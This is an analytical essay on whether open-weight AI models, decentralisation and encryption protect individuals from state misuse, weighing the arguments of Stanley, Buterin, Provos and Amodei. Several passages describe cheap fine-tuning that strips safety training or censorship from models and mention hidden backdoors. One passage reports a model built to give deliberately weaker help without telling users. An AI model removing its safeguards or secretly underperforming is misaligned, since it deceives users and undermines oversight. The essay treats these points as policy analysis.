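# Open and closed AI models, decentralisation and encryption as protection against state misuse

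## Open and closed models, decentralised systems and encryption: the basic ideas

AI models that anyone can download, computing spread across many owners, and encrypted communication all reduce how far a person depends on one company or one network. Some people therefore value them as protection against governments, arguing that a state finds it harder to watch, censor or cut off someone whose tools have no central operator it can pressure. Others answer that the same tools help hostile states and criminals, or that they still leave power with whoever owns the most computers and commands the police.

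A journalist who wants an AI model to summarise a leaked document can paste it into a chatbot on a company's website, which sends the text to that company's servers, or run a model on her own laptop, where the text stays. Newsrooms already face this choice. One session in the programme of Dataharvest (2026), a conference for investigative journalists, covered projects that the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK had carried out with models on its own or leased machines, including an analysis of 9,000 court verdicts. The reasons given in the session description were that hosted models sometimes refuse the material under investigation and that some data is too sensitive to send to a large technology company. An introductory workshop at Dataharvest taught reporters to run models on an ordinary computer so that they could avoid sending sensitive data to such companies.

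When the journalist uses the website, the company that runs the model is the provider. It can normally read and log the document, and it can refuse the request or close her account. A government that wants any of this done can go to the provider, and the journalist may never find out. When she runs a model on her laptop, there is no provider. The model may still refuse, because its developer can train it to, but she can alter it or pick another. Police who want the document have to seize the laptop or break into it, so they must already have singled her out. A leased machine falls between the two, since its owner can switch it off.

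*On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) identifies privacy, invented answers and the labour of checking them as concerns for newsrooms. Moving a model onto a laptop can help with privacy, but not with the other two.

### Weights, training, inference and fine-tuning

The model behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, along with the code that passes text through them. Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which for most purposes means its number of weights. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts the text well. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Training is the expensive part, and Bengio, Clare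 and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in the *International AI Safety Report*.

Inference is running a finished model to get an answer. It takes far less compute (chips and running time) than training, though the machine still has to hold the model's weights in memory. Someone who could never afford to train a model can therefore use a laptop to run one that somebody else has trained. A model that runs on hardware the user controls is called a local model. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and most of them do not fit on a laptop.

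Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that changes how an existing model behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to stop it from helping with harmful acts. Much of the later argument depends on the fact that anyone who holds the weights can remove a censor's instructions or a refusal to help build a weapon in the same way.

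### From hosted service to full publication

Developers choose how much of a model to hand over. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they cannot interact with the model |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website (Midjourney v7) |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software (Claude 4) |
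| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's terms (GPT-5) |
| Open-weight | Download the model, run it and alter it (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study the training as well, within the licence (BLOOM) |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use |

The first four count as closed models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a closed model as one whose developer controls access to the weights and forbids, mediates or oversees any change to them. Customers who fine-tune a model through an API still depend on the provider, even though the arrangement can look like ownership. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that OpenAI requires fine-tuning customers to keep their data on its servers and restricts what they may train the model on.

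Once the weights are public, the developer cannot get them back. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force fixes onto copies that other people hold. This appeals to people who fear their government, because an order to withdraw the model would come too late, but it worries people who fear what other users will do, because mistakes cannot be undone. One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

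### Why downloadable weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of "open source" for software, also defines the term for AI. Under version 1.0 of its AI definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Companies and newspapers often use the term more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

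Well-known models fall short of full openness in different ways. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited certain uses. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence, for a Chinese model released in 2026, lets anyone download, run and fine-tune the model free of charge, but a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model, has a permissive licence, but its developer has disclosed little about the original training data beyond its languages and its size, 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), according to the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry.

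The licence terms hardly matter for the journalist. Moonshot exempts internal use from its conditions, and a licence does little to stop prohibited use anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. The terms matter more to large hosting companies, which have assets to lose in a lawsuit. People without powerful hardware rely on these companies.

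Missing training data is a more serious limit. Nobel and colleagues compare the weights to a baked cake, from which nobody can work out the exact ingredients. Outsiders can adjust such a model, but they cannot rebuild it differently or easily learn why it behaves as it does. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example most relevant to governments. Users soon found that DeepSeek's models censored subjects the Chinese government wants suppressed, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search company Perplexity then fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship, which nobody outside the developer could have done with a closed model. Stanley is unsure how thorough such a repair can be. Fine-tuning may restore material that the model learned and was then trained to withhold, but the gap may be much harder to fill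 if the developer left the material out of the original training data. Without a record of that data, an outsider has trouble telling which happened.

### Open weights, decentralisation and encryption

Whether a model's weights are open determines who may hold a copy of it. Decentralisation concerns who owns the machines, and encryption concerns who can read the data. A system can have any one of these without the others, though people often talk as if they came together.

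The model on DeepSeek's website has open weights, but the service is neither decentralised nor end-to-end encrypted. When DeepSeek (2025) published R1, it opened a chat page and an API the same day. Anyone could download the model, but people who used the chat page were running it on the company's machines, and the company could read what they typed.

Ordinary email is decentralised but involves no AI model. Thousands of organisations run mail servers and none of them controls the whole system, but each can read the unencrypted messages it stores. Systems that are decentralised but neither open nor encrypted are rarer in AI, because a stranger whose computer runs an entire model must usually hold its weights, and can copy them. Decentralised training, in which computers in many places train one model together over ordinary internet connections, raises the same problem.

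WhatsApp is encrypted but neither open nor decentralised. Meta owns the service and keeps its software closed, but only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to the end-to-end encrypted messages, so Meta cannot read them. Some governments have responded by proposing client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption.

This protection is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the machine at the other end has to process the text to answer it. Confer, a chatbot from the founder of the messaging app Signal, tries to provide it by encrypting conversations with a key that stays on the user's device, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American group that trains journalists in digital security. A broader technique is confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware meant to keep even the machine's operator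 from reading it.

The journalist runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, so she sends no message that could be intercepted. If police seize the laptop, whether they can read the document depends on disk encryption, which is separate from the encryption of messages.

### Four routes of state misuse

State misuse, as the term is used from here on, is the use of government power against individuals by any of four routes.

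Surveillance is the most familiar form of state misuse. A government reads what people write to one another or to an AI system, or uses AI to sort through what it has collected. Control of information means trying to decide what people can read and say, by blocking a service or shaping what a model will discuss, as with DeepSeek's restrictions on discussing Tiananmen.

Pressure on providers means ordering a company to hand over data, change a service or withdraw it. Governments often use such orders for surveillance or censorship, so the categories overlap. Pressure still deserves separate treatment because it works only where there is a provider to pressure, and because it can take a tool away from someone without anyone reading what they wrote.

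The last route is the seizure or entrenchment of power, in which a leader or faction uses AI to take control unlawfully or to make its own removal impossible. It might, for instance, give machines the work of officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order. The journalist's laptop prevents a provider from logging her questions, but it does not stop a coup. Anyone who thinks that open models guard against coups needs a longer argument about how widely AI ability is spread through a society.

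The risks also depend on which government is misusing its power. A person's own government can arrest her, search her home and ban her software. A foreign government usually cannot, but it can give orders to companies on its soil, break into computers remotely and influence the models those companies publish. If a Norwegian reporter uses an American chatbot, American authorities can serve orders on the provider that holds her data, while Norwegian police can search her home or arrest her. If she instead downloads DeepSeek R1 and runs it on her own computer, she sends no data to China, but the Chinese government can still have some influence over the answers she gets, because the model was trained to avoid certain subjects.

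### Open releases from 2019 to 2026

The modern argument over releasing weights began with GPT-2. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and published the full weights in November. By then its partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. The company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it could not be aware of every threat.

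In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Stanley recounts that Meta sent takedown requests but the weights kept spreading. In June, two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive that anyone in the world could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight". Their letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published under the heading *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), also acknowledged that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies threatened to entrench those companies.

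By 2025 some of the strongest developers were releasing model weights as a deliberate strategy. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and reported that it performed on a par with o1, then a leading closed model from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open release. On 5 August OpenAI published two models under the name gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the company first fine-tuned the larger one on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and released it because the fine-tuned version stayed below OpenAI's own threshold for high capability. Six months later Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight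 models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available, although Moonshot did not release the weights until 27 July. From then on, as the newsletter Interconnected noted, anyone with the considerable hardware required could run the model without dealing with Moonshot. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as GPT-2 had, in a download of 1.56 terabytes. The download is about a hundred times the size of the memory that the smaller gpt-oss model needs. Seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. If one refused a journalist or received a government order, she could try another, but she would still have to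 send her document to a machine that somebody else owned.

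## The case that openness protects people from governments

Much of the reasoning behind the argument for openness comes from George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, published ten weeks after Hiroshima. Orwell thought that how difficult the bomb was to make would affect how much power states held over their citizens. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive, but that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets and rifles democratic ones. Almost any country could make a musket, and rebels could smuggle rifles, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully.

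Orwell qualified this in two ways that matter for AI. A simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He also wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might instead have "plunged us back into barbarism".

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) applied the distinction to chatbots in four essays in August and September 2025. In the first, *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), he recalls thinking in 2022 that ChatGPT looked like a tank, because only a few giant companies could build such a system. By 2025 he saw reasons to hope for something closer to a musket. In his worst case, a handful of organisations control the models that everyone uses, and can filter what people learn, refuse to serve some of them, and record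 what they ask. A government could benefit from this without owning the models, because big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments. He compares AI companies to credit card companies, which have blocked payments to journalists whom officials disliked.

Stanley thinks a technology's effect on state power also depends on its design and the laws around it. Soviet dissidents used copying machines to spread forbidden texts, but manufacturers can make a copier mark each page so that investigators can trace it to the machine. Broadcast television suits a despot, but laws on independence and competition can prevent him from controlling it.

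### Stanley's three tests

Stanley judges which way language models are heading by looking at who can train them, who can run them on their own hardware, and whether open models keep up with closed ones.

*Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025) reported that GPT-4 had cost over $100 million to train, but that spending more no longer seemed to improve models much. One expert it quotes said that GPT-4.5 used about a hundred times as much computing power as GPT-4 but was only slightly better on ordinary users' measures. If returns had levelled off, smaller organisations could have caught up. That evidence is now dated, because models have improved a great deal since then and competing has become more expensive. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions.

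The case for openness can survive this as long as someone who can afford to train a strong model also publishes it. But that differs from Orwell's case, in which almost any country could make the musket. Stanley compares nuclear power, which needs central control and tight security, with solar power, which can work at small scale. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a forum post answering Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that small groups can use solar panels but only large groups can manufacture them. Similarly, people can keep the open-weight models they have, but they depend on a few companies, and on the governments those companies answer to, for new ones.

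People can run some powerful open models on their own laptops, but not the largest ones. According to Stanley's *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025), a consumer laptop could run a model as powerful as GPT-4 by late 2024. Developers achieved this partly through distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's predictions, and partly through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 32 bits per weight to 8 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, often with little loss of quality. Another technique, mixture of experts, uses only part of the model at a time. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but activates about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. This reduces computation but not memory, so the largest open models still need far more memory than a laptop has.

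Stanley also raises an objection to his own argument, quoting Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike: "people don't want to run their own servers". Anyone can set up an email server, yet most people use Gmail or one of a few other large services. Stanley still values the option as an escape valve for the few who need it. Those few may include dissidents, but the option does little for the millions who never think to use it.

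Later evidence has been more favourable to Stanley's view that open models can keep up with closed ones. He cites a survey in which an AI-focused audience guessed, on average, that open models would take 16 months to reproduce the best closed one. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. Stanley attributes the spread of know-how largely to researchers, who want credit for their work and take ideas with them when they change jobs, which Californian law makes easy. How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. Last year's model is good enough for a reporter translating a leaked contract, but it may not be for someone trying to secure a computer against a state's newest hacking tools.

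### What each step assumes

The argument from these tests that openness protects people from a government has three main steps, and each depends on a premise that could be false.

A single order cannot withdraw a model that many people hold. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for all its customers after a US export-control order, and Provos (2026) concluded in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* that "resilience requires a model no one else can recall". This assumes that people downloaded the model before the order and have machines that can run it, or can reach a host the order does not bind. A government could also ban possession. Enforcing the ban against each owner would be harder than sending an order to one company, but the government could punish a few owners to deter the rest.

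A single censor also cannot read everyone's questions if people ask them on their own machines. With hosted models, the state can work through the provider. Stanley mentions a security centre that urged the US government to partner with AI companies to share "suspicious patterns of user behavior". This protection depends on people running models themselves, on devices that nobody has broken into. Even then, the state loses only the easy way to watch everybody and can still target individuals.

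The remaining step in the argument is that no owner can secretly alter an open model's answers. Provos's account of Fable 5 shows what such interference might look like, although the owner was a company. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the model would deliberately give weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier models, without telling users when it did so. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, it made the intervention visible within days. Provos could not tell whether the mechanism had ever affected his own work, and he kept the model away from any code that mattered. A government could order a provider to do the same on political subjects, and users would have the same trouble detecting it.

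Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody else can alter that copy. This protects users only if outsiders can find whatever the developer put in beforehand. Users quickly noticed the censorship in Chinese models because they knew which questions to ask. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger, would be much harder to find. Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, lists backdoors among the dangers he tries to guard against.

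### The industry letter of July 2026

The largest public campaign for open weights argues on economic and security grounds rather than for protection from governments. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that downloadable models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training their own, and that the resulting competition lowers prices. They say customers can keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one supplier. They also say outsiders can inspect open models and repair their flaws, whereas closed ones can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They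 ask policymakers to widen access to computing power and to avoid premature restrictions.

The letter does not argue that openness protects anyone from their own government, and it does not mention surveillance, censorship or dissent. It applies the word "sovereignty" to institutions and to America, and it presents the US military as a satisfied user of open-source software. The signatories want customers to have control over their data. That control could help a newspaper keep its files away from the police, but it could also help a police force run a model without a provider monitoring its use.

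Many of the signatories would also profit. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers that can run open models, and Palantir sells software to governments. OpenAI and Google signed too, although their best-known models are closed. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, is not on the list, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a reply. None of this makes anyone's argument wrong, but the number of signatures is poor evidence that open weights protect individuals, because the signatories did not claim this.

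### Versions that start from the individual

The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* programme supports open-source AI tools for dissidents and documents how authoritarian governments use AI against them. Its guide warns that AI providers may face legal requests from such governments, and advises users of ordinary chatbots not to type anything they would not want to see in a newspaper. It recommends encrypted services or a local model for sensitive work, and a local model on an offline computer for the greatest privacy. It acknowledges that personal devices cannot run anything as capable as the best hosted models.

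HRF makes the fairly modest claim that these tools let a small group of activists translate documents, build websites and analyse information without a large staff and without exposing its members. The same programme lists government uses of AI, including facial recognition, automated censorship and predicting who will become a dissident. Using a private chatbot does not protect activists from facial recognition in the street.

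Niels Provos, a security engineer, puts the claim more strongly, writing that an open-weight model on your own hardware "takes every government out of your execution loop". He applies this to China as much as to the United States, because a firm that swapped an American hosted model for a Chinese one would still depend on a foreign vendor. But Provos is writing mainly for companies that fear suddenly losing a supplier. His advice suits a Canadian bank worried about the US government. It does much less to protect the bank's customers from the Canadian government, because the bank has premises and directors in Canada and must answer a Canadian court order wherever its model runs.

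Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, which signed the July letter, is worried about private laboratories. He objects that a few companies now decide who may work at the frontier and on what, and says that "good intentions are not a governance system". He takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a partly publicly funded research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists to do frontier work. That could weaken the companies' control, but it would offer less protection against a government, since a government that paid for the computers could also stop paying.

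In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) fears that AI will remove a practical limit on state power. He cites a Chinese proverb, that the sky is high and the emperor far away. Even a harsh ruler had limited attention and had to rely on local agents, so people kept some freedom in practice. OpenAI could serve more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin thinks similar methods might let a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, control a whole country. Robot armies would also replace soldiers who might refuse an order.

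Vitalik Buterin proposes "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority, such as more secure software, better indoor air filtering and openly published vaccines. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. He argues that spreading AI widely may prevent one particular group from becoming dictators, but that where attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and staying in charge permanently. He therefore thinks open models can help protect freedom but are not enough.

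Buterin also accepts more control over hardware than most advocates of openness would. He would begin with legal liability, preferably for users. If that proved too weak, he suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it keep running only if three international bodies sign an approval every week. In an emergency, they could withhold their signatures and cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would cover all such machines or none, which would make it hard for a government to exempt its own army. Laptops would be exempt, so a dissident would keep her local model while the state lost its data centres, at least for a while. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. He does not explain why the strongest militaries would agree to install the chip.

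His own experience shows that a laptop is not yet enough for every task. In April 2026 he reported that his local setup could transcribe, summarise and translate well. When it failed at a difficult piece of cryptographic programming, he sent the problem to Claude.

### How far the comparison with encryption holds

Supporters of open weights often compare them with encryption, which also spread as freely copied software and also frustrates the police. The comparison holds for some uses of a model. If a journalist asks private questions to a model running on her own laptop, her privacy doesn't depend on how many other people have the same model, or who they are.

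The comparison with encryption breaks down when an open model is supposed to give its user power as well as privacy. Encryption strongly favours the defender, because each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try while adding almost no work for the user. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a billion machines each testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion years to try them all. A state therefore gains almost nothing from owning more computers, and has to steal the key or break into the device instead.

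An open model gives its user no such margin. The state can download the same weights, and with ten thousand times the hardware it can run ten thousand times as many copies, or let each copy work longer on a hard problem. Some copies could read intercepted messages while others look for a way into the journalist's laptop. Provos reports that open-weight models can already find new software vulnerabilities from start to finish. The journalist can use a model to find and fix the same flaws, but she has only one machine to run it on. Orwell's condition matters here too, because the state can answer her model by running many more copies of it.

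Buterin, who has spent his career on cryptographic systems, also distinguishes AI from encryption. In 2023 he described AI as a new type of mind that might overtake human beings, rather than "just another technology" like encryption, guns and the printing press.

The usual reply is that governments once treated encryption as a weapon too. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996, and federal prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad. They dropped the case, and banks, shops and government departments now depend on strong encryption. This history is a good reason to distrust the label "weapon" and to doubt that export rules can contain something anyone can copy. It is weaker evidence that open models are harmless, because encryption can hide a plan for an attack but, unlike a model,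 cannot help someone write it.

Encryption also won partly because businesses needed it, so the July letter may matter more than its contents suggest. A government that wanted to ban downloadable models would have to take on 270 companies, some of them among the richest in the world. But many of those companies, unlike the journalist, could live with a rule that let licensed firms host open models and barred private individuals from running them.

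## The case for keeping the most capable models closed

A developer can publish a closed model later, but it can't close a model again after publishing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk, and people who want the most capable models kept closed usually start from it. Most of them don't object to open models in general. They think mistakes become more dangerous as models become more capable, so a developer in doubt should keep its model closed, since it can reverse that decision.

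### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it, limit their requests, investigate abuse, close accounts, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the company has none of these powers over a downloaded copy.

If an interior ministry rents a model to sort ten million intercepted messages by how disloyal their authors sound, the provider may notice and can refuse the work. If the weights are public, the ministry can download them, as can the dissidents it is looking for, and use the model without the developer finding out.

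The developer may have trained the model to refuse such work, but anyone with the weights can undo that training cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar to GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed weights do not rule out the attack, but the provider of a closed model can detect it and cut off the customer. Toh and Jain conclude that safety tests on a published model reveal little about the versions other people will make from it.

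An open-weight developer therefore has to get its judgement right before release, which is hard to do with the available tests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic admitted it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had made the model available to the public, but could still tighten the filters or withdraw it if the worry proved justified.

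Keeping the best models closed delays wider access to their capabilities for a limited time. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months across general benchmarks. A few months can greatly help a company find and fix flaws in its software, but they help much less against an engineered virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take years.

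### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a statement on the company's website on 27 July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

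Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build stronger models than the United States has. It could then use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more deeply than it can now. He says this danger does not depend on whether the models are open. The most dangerous one might be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, for drones, and to its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

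Amodei is also worried, though less so, about people using powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and about models with serious alignment problems, which do not reliably do what people intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks because guardrails are hard to apply, nobody can monitor use, and release is permanent. But he thinks banning American companies from using the models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

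Instead of a ban, Amodei asks the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, the training of models on a stronger model's outputs. He also wants to require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He concedes that this testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China's interests too.

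Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputes its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In his view, whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

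Such tests could still restrict open models. A tester can take a provider's filters and monitoring into account when judging a closed model, but has to assume that somebody will strip the safeguards from an open one, so an open model could get a worse result than an equally capable closed one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei proposed letting the government block any model that poses unacceptable risks, based on outside tests. That rule could stop developers from publishing the strongest open models, even without mentioning open weights. Amodei allows for a different outcome, and points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that may make open models safer.

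### Why the argument depends on chips

The most dangerous model may be one that the Chinese state trains in secret, and keeping American weights closed does little to prevent that. Closed weights could matter more against the many governments that cannot train a leading model, because they would have to rent one, steal one or use something weaker. Controls on chips are meant to protect against states that train their own.

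Amodei starts from the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing to train them. China makes few advanced chips, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as saying that the country is several years behind the United States in producing them in quantity. He concludes that China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips. Distillation partly gets around the chip shortage because it needs much less computing than training from scratch. He believes it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

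Even if all of this is correct, it does little to protect someone living in China from her own government. Military superiority depends on whose models are better, but surveillance only requires a model good enough to read and sort people's messages, and a model a few months behind the best is probably good enough. Chip controls may protect her in another way, because a state also needs chips to run its models, and with fewer chips it would have to read fewer messages or read them less carefully. This is a stronger reason to think the controls protect individuals than their effect on the race to build the best model, which is the focus of Amodei's statement.

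The controls could also make things harder for dissidents who rely on open models. Hedlin notes that most capable open models are Chinese, and Amodei acknowledges that many of the companies he accuses of distillation publish their weights. If his measures worked, the best models dissidents could download would probably fall further behind. Hedlin would rather the United States made safer open-weight models a national priority than left the field to China. That might give dissidents strong models without Chinese censorship, but their governments could download them too.

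### Tiered access

Several proposals try to avoid a single rule for all models. Özcan and colleagues would decide how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. Toh and Jain would sort users as well as models and put regulators, rather than developers, in charge.

| Tier | Intended for | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Open |
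| Exploration | Research, development and business | Registration and recorded use, with tighter controls on stronger models | Open or restricted |
| Frontier | The most capable systems, in fields such as defence and finance | Vetted organisations, with full logs | Not public |

Four ratings determine a model's tier: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). The model goes in the highest tier that any of these ratings gives it, so T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). For example, a model offered for classrooms goes in the frontier tier if its autonomy rating puts it there.

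Toh and Jain also express access as a number X between 0 and 1, where 1 means that anyone can download the model anonymously. X must not exceed a ceiling B(C, A, D, S), which never rises as C, A or D increases and never falls as demonstrated safety, S, improves. The ceiling reaches zero at a level of capability that they think nobody should build. The mathematics makes their principle precise, but the curves they draw for B are illustrative, so a regulator could not use them to decide where to set the limits.

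*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) questions whether capability thresholds are enough. Two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if a substitute for one is already available, or if defenders can use one sooner. It also questions whether access controls restrict the people who cause most concern. An intelligence agency might steal the weights or open accounts through a front company, while a dissident in a country the provider does not serve may have no access. Amodei's June proposals would require developers to protect their weights against theft, which would solve only part of this problem.

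Toh and Jain's scheme has a serious drawback for someone who fears the state. A defence ministry could qualify for the strongest models, while a journalist might have to identify herself to use anything beyond the learning tier, creating a record of her use that the police might later demand. Toh and Jain accept that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands, and hope to limit this with a broad middle tier and frontier access for vetted researchers and auditors. They also concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless.

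### Who restrains the provider

A provider's power to refuse an abusive government offers little protection if that government can get an equally good model elsewhere. This is a strong reason not to publish the most capable weights, because a single release would let the government bypass every company that refused. A rival company that agreed to serve the government would have the same effect, so keeping models closed protects against misuse only if all the leading providers refuse, or if a law makes them refuse.

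It also gives those providers a great deal of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Amodei shares some of the concern. In his January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and warns that they could use their products to "brainwash" their users.

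His answer in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is to have governments and companies check each other, because he worries that neither can safely be trusted with AI alone. Regulation would constrain the companies, and they would also divide power internally more than ordinary businesses do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Such a trust may restrain a chief executive, but a journalist cannot appeal to it if the company closes her account. Protests can also restrain a provider, as they did over Claude Fable 5's weakened answers, but only when users know what the company is doing.

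### Governments with privileged access

Amodei wants democratic governments to have powerful AI, and Anthropic supplies it to American defence and intelligence agencies. This could leave citizens exposed to their own government. Amodei proposes a rule, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds it harder to draw the line on autonomous weapons, because they also have legitimate defensive uses.

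In June he made this rule more specific. Fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and a legal panel or the courts might control an off switch. The government could not use such weapons at home, or get around privacy protections by buying bulk data from companies. Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case.

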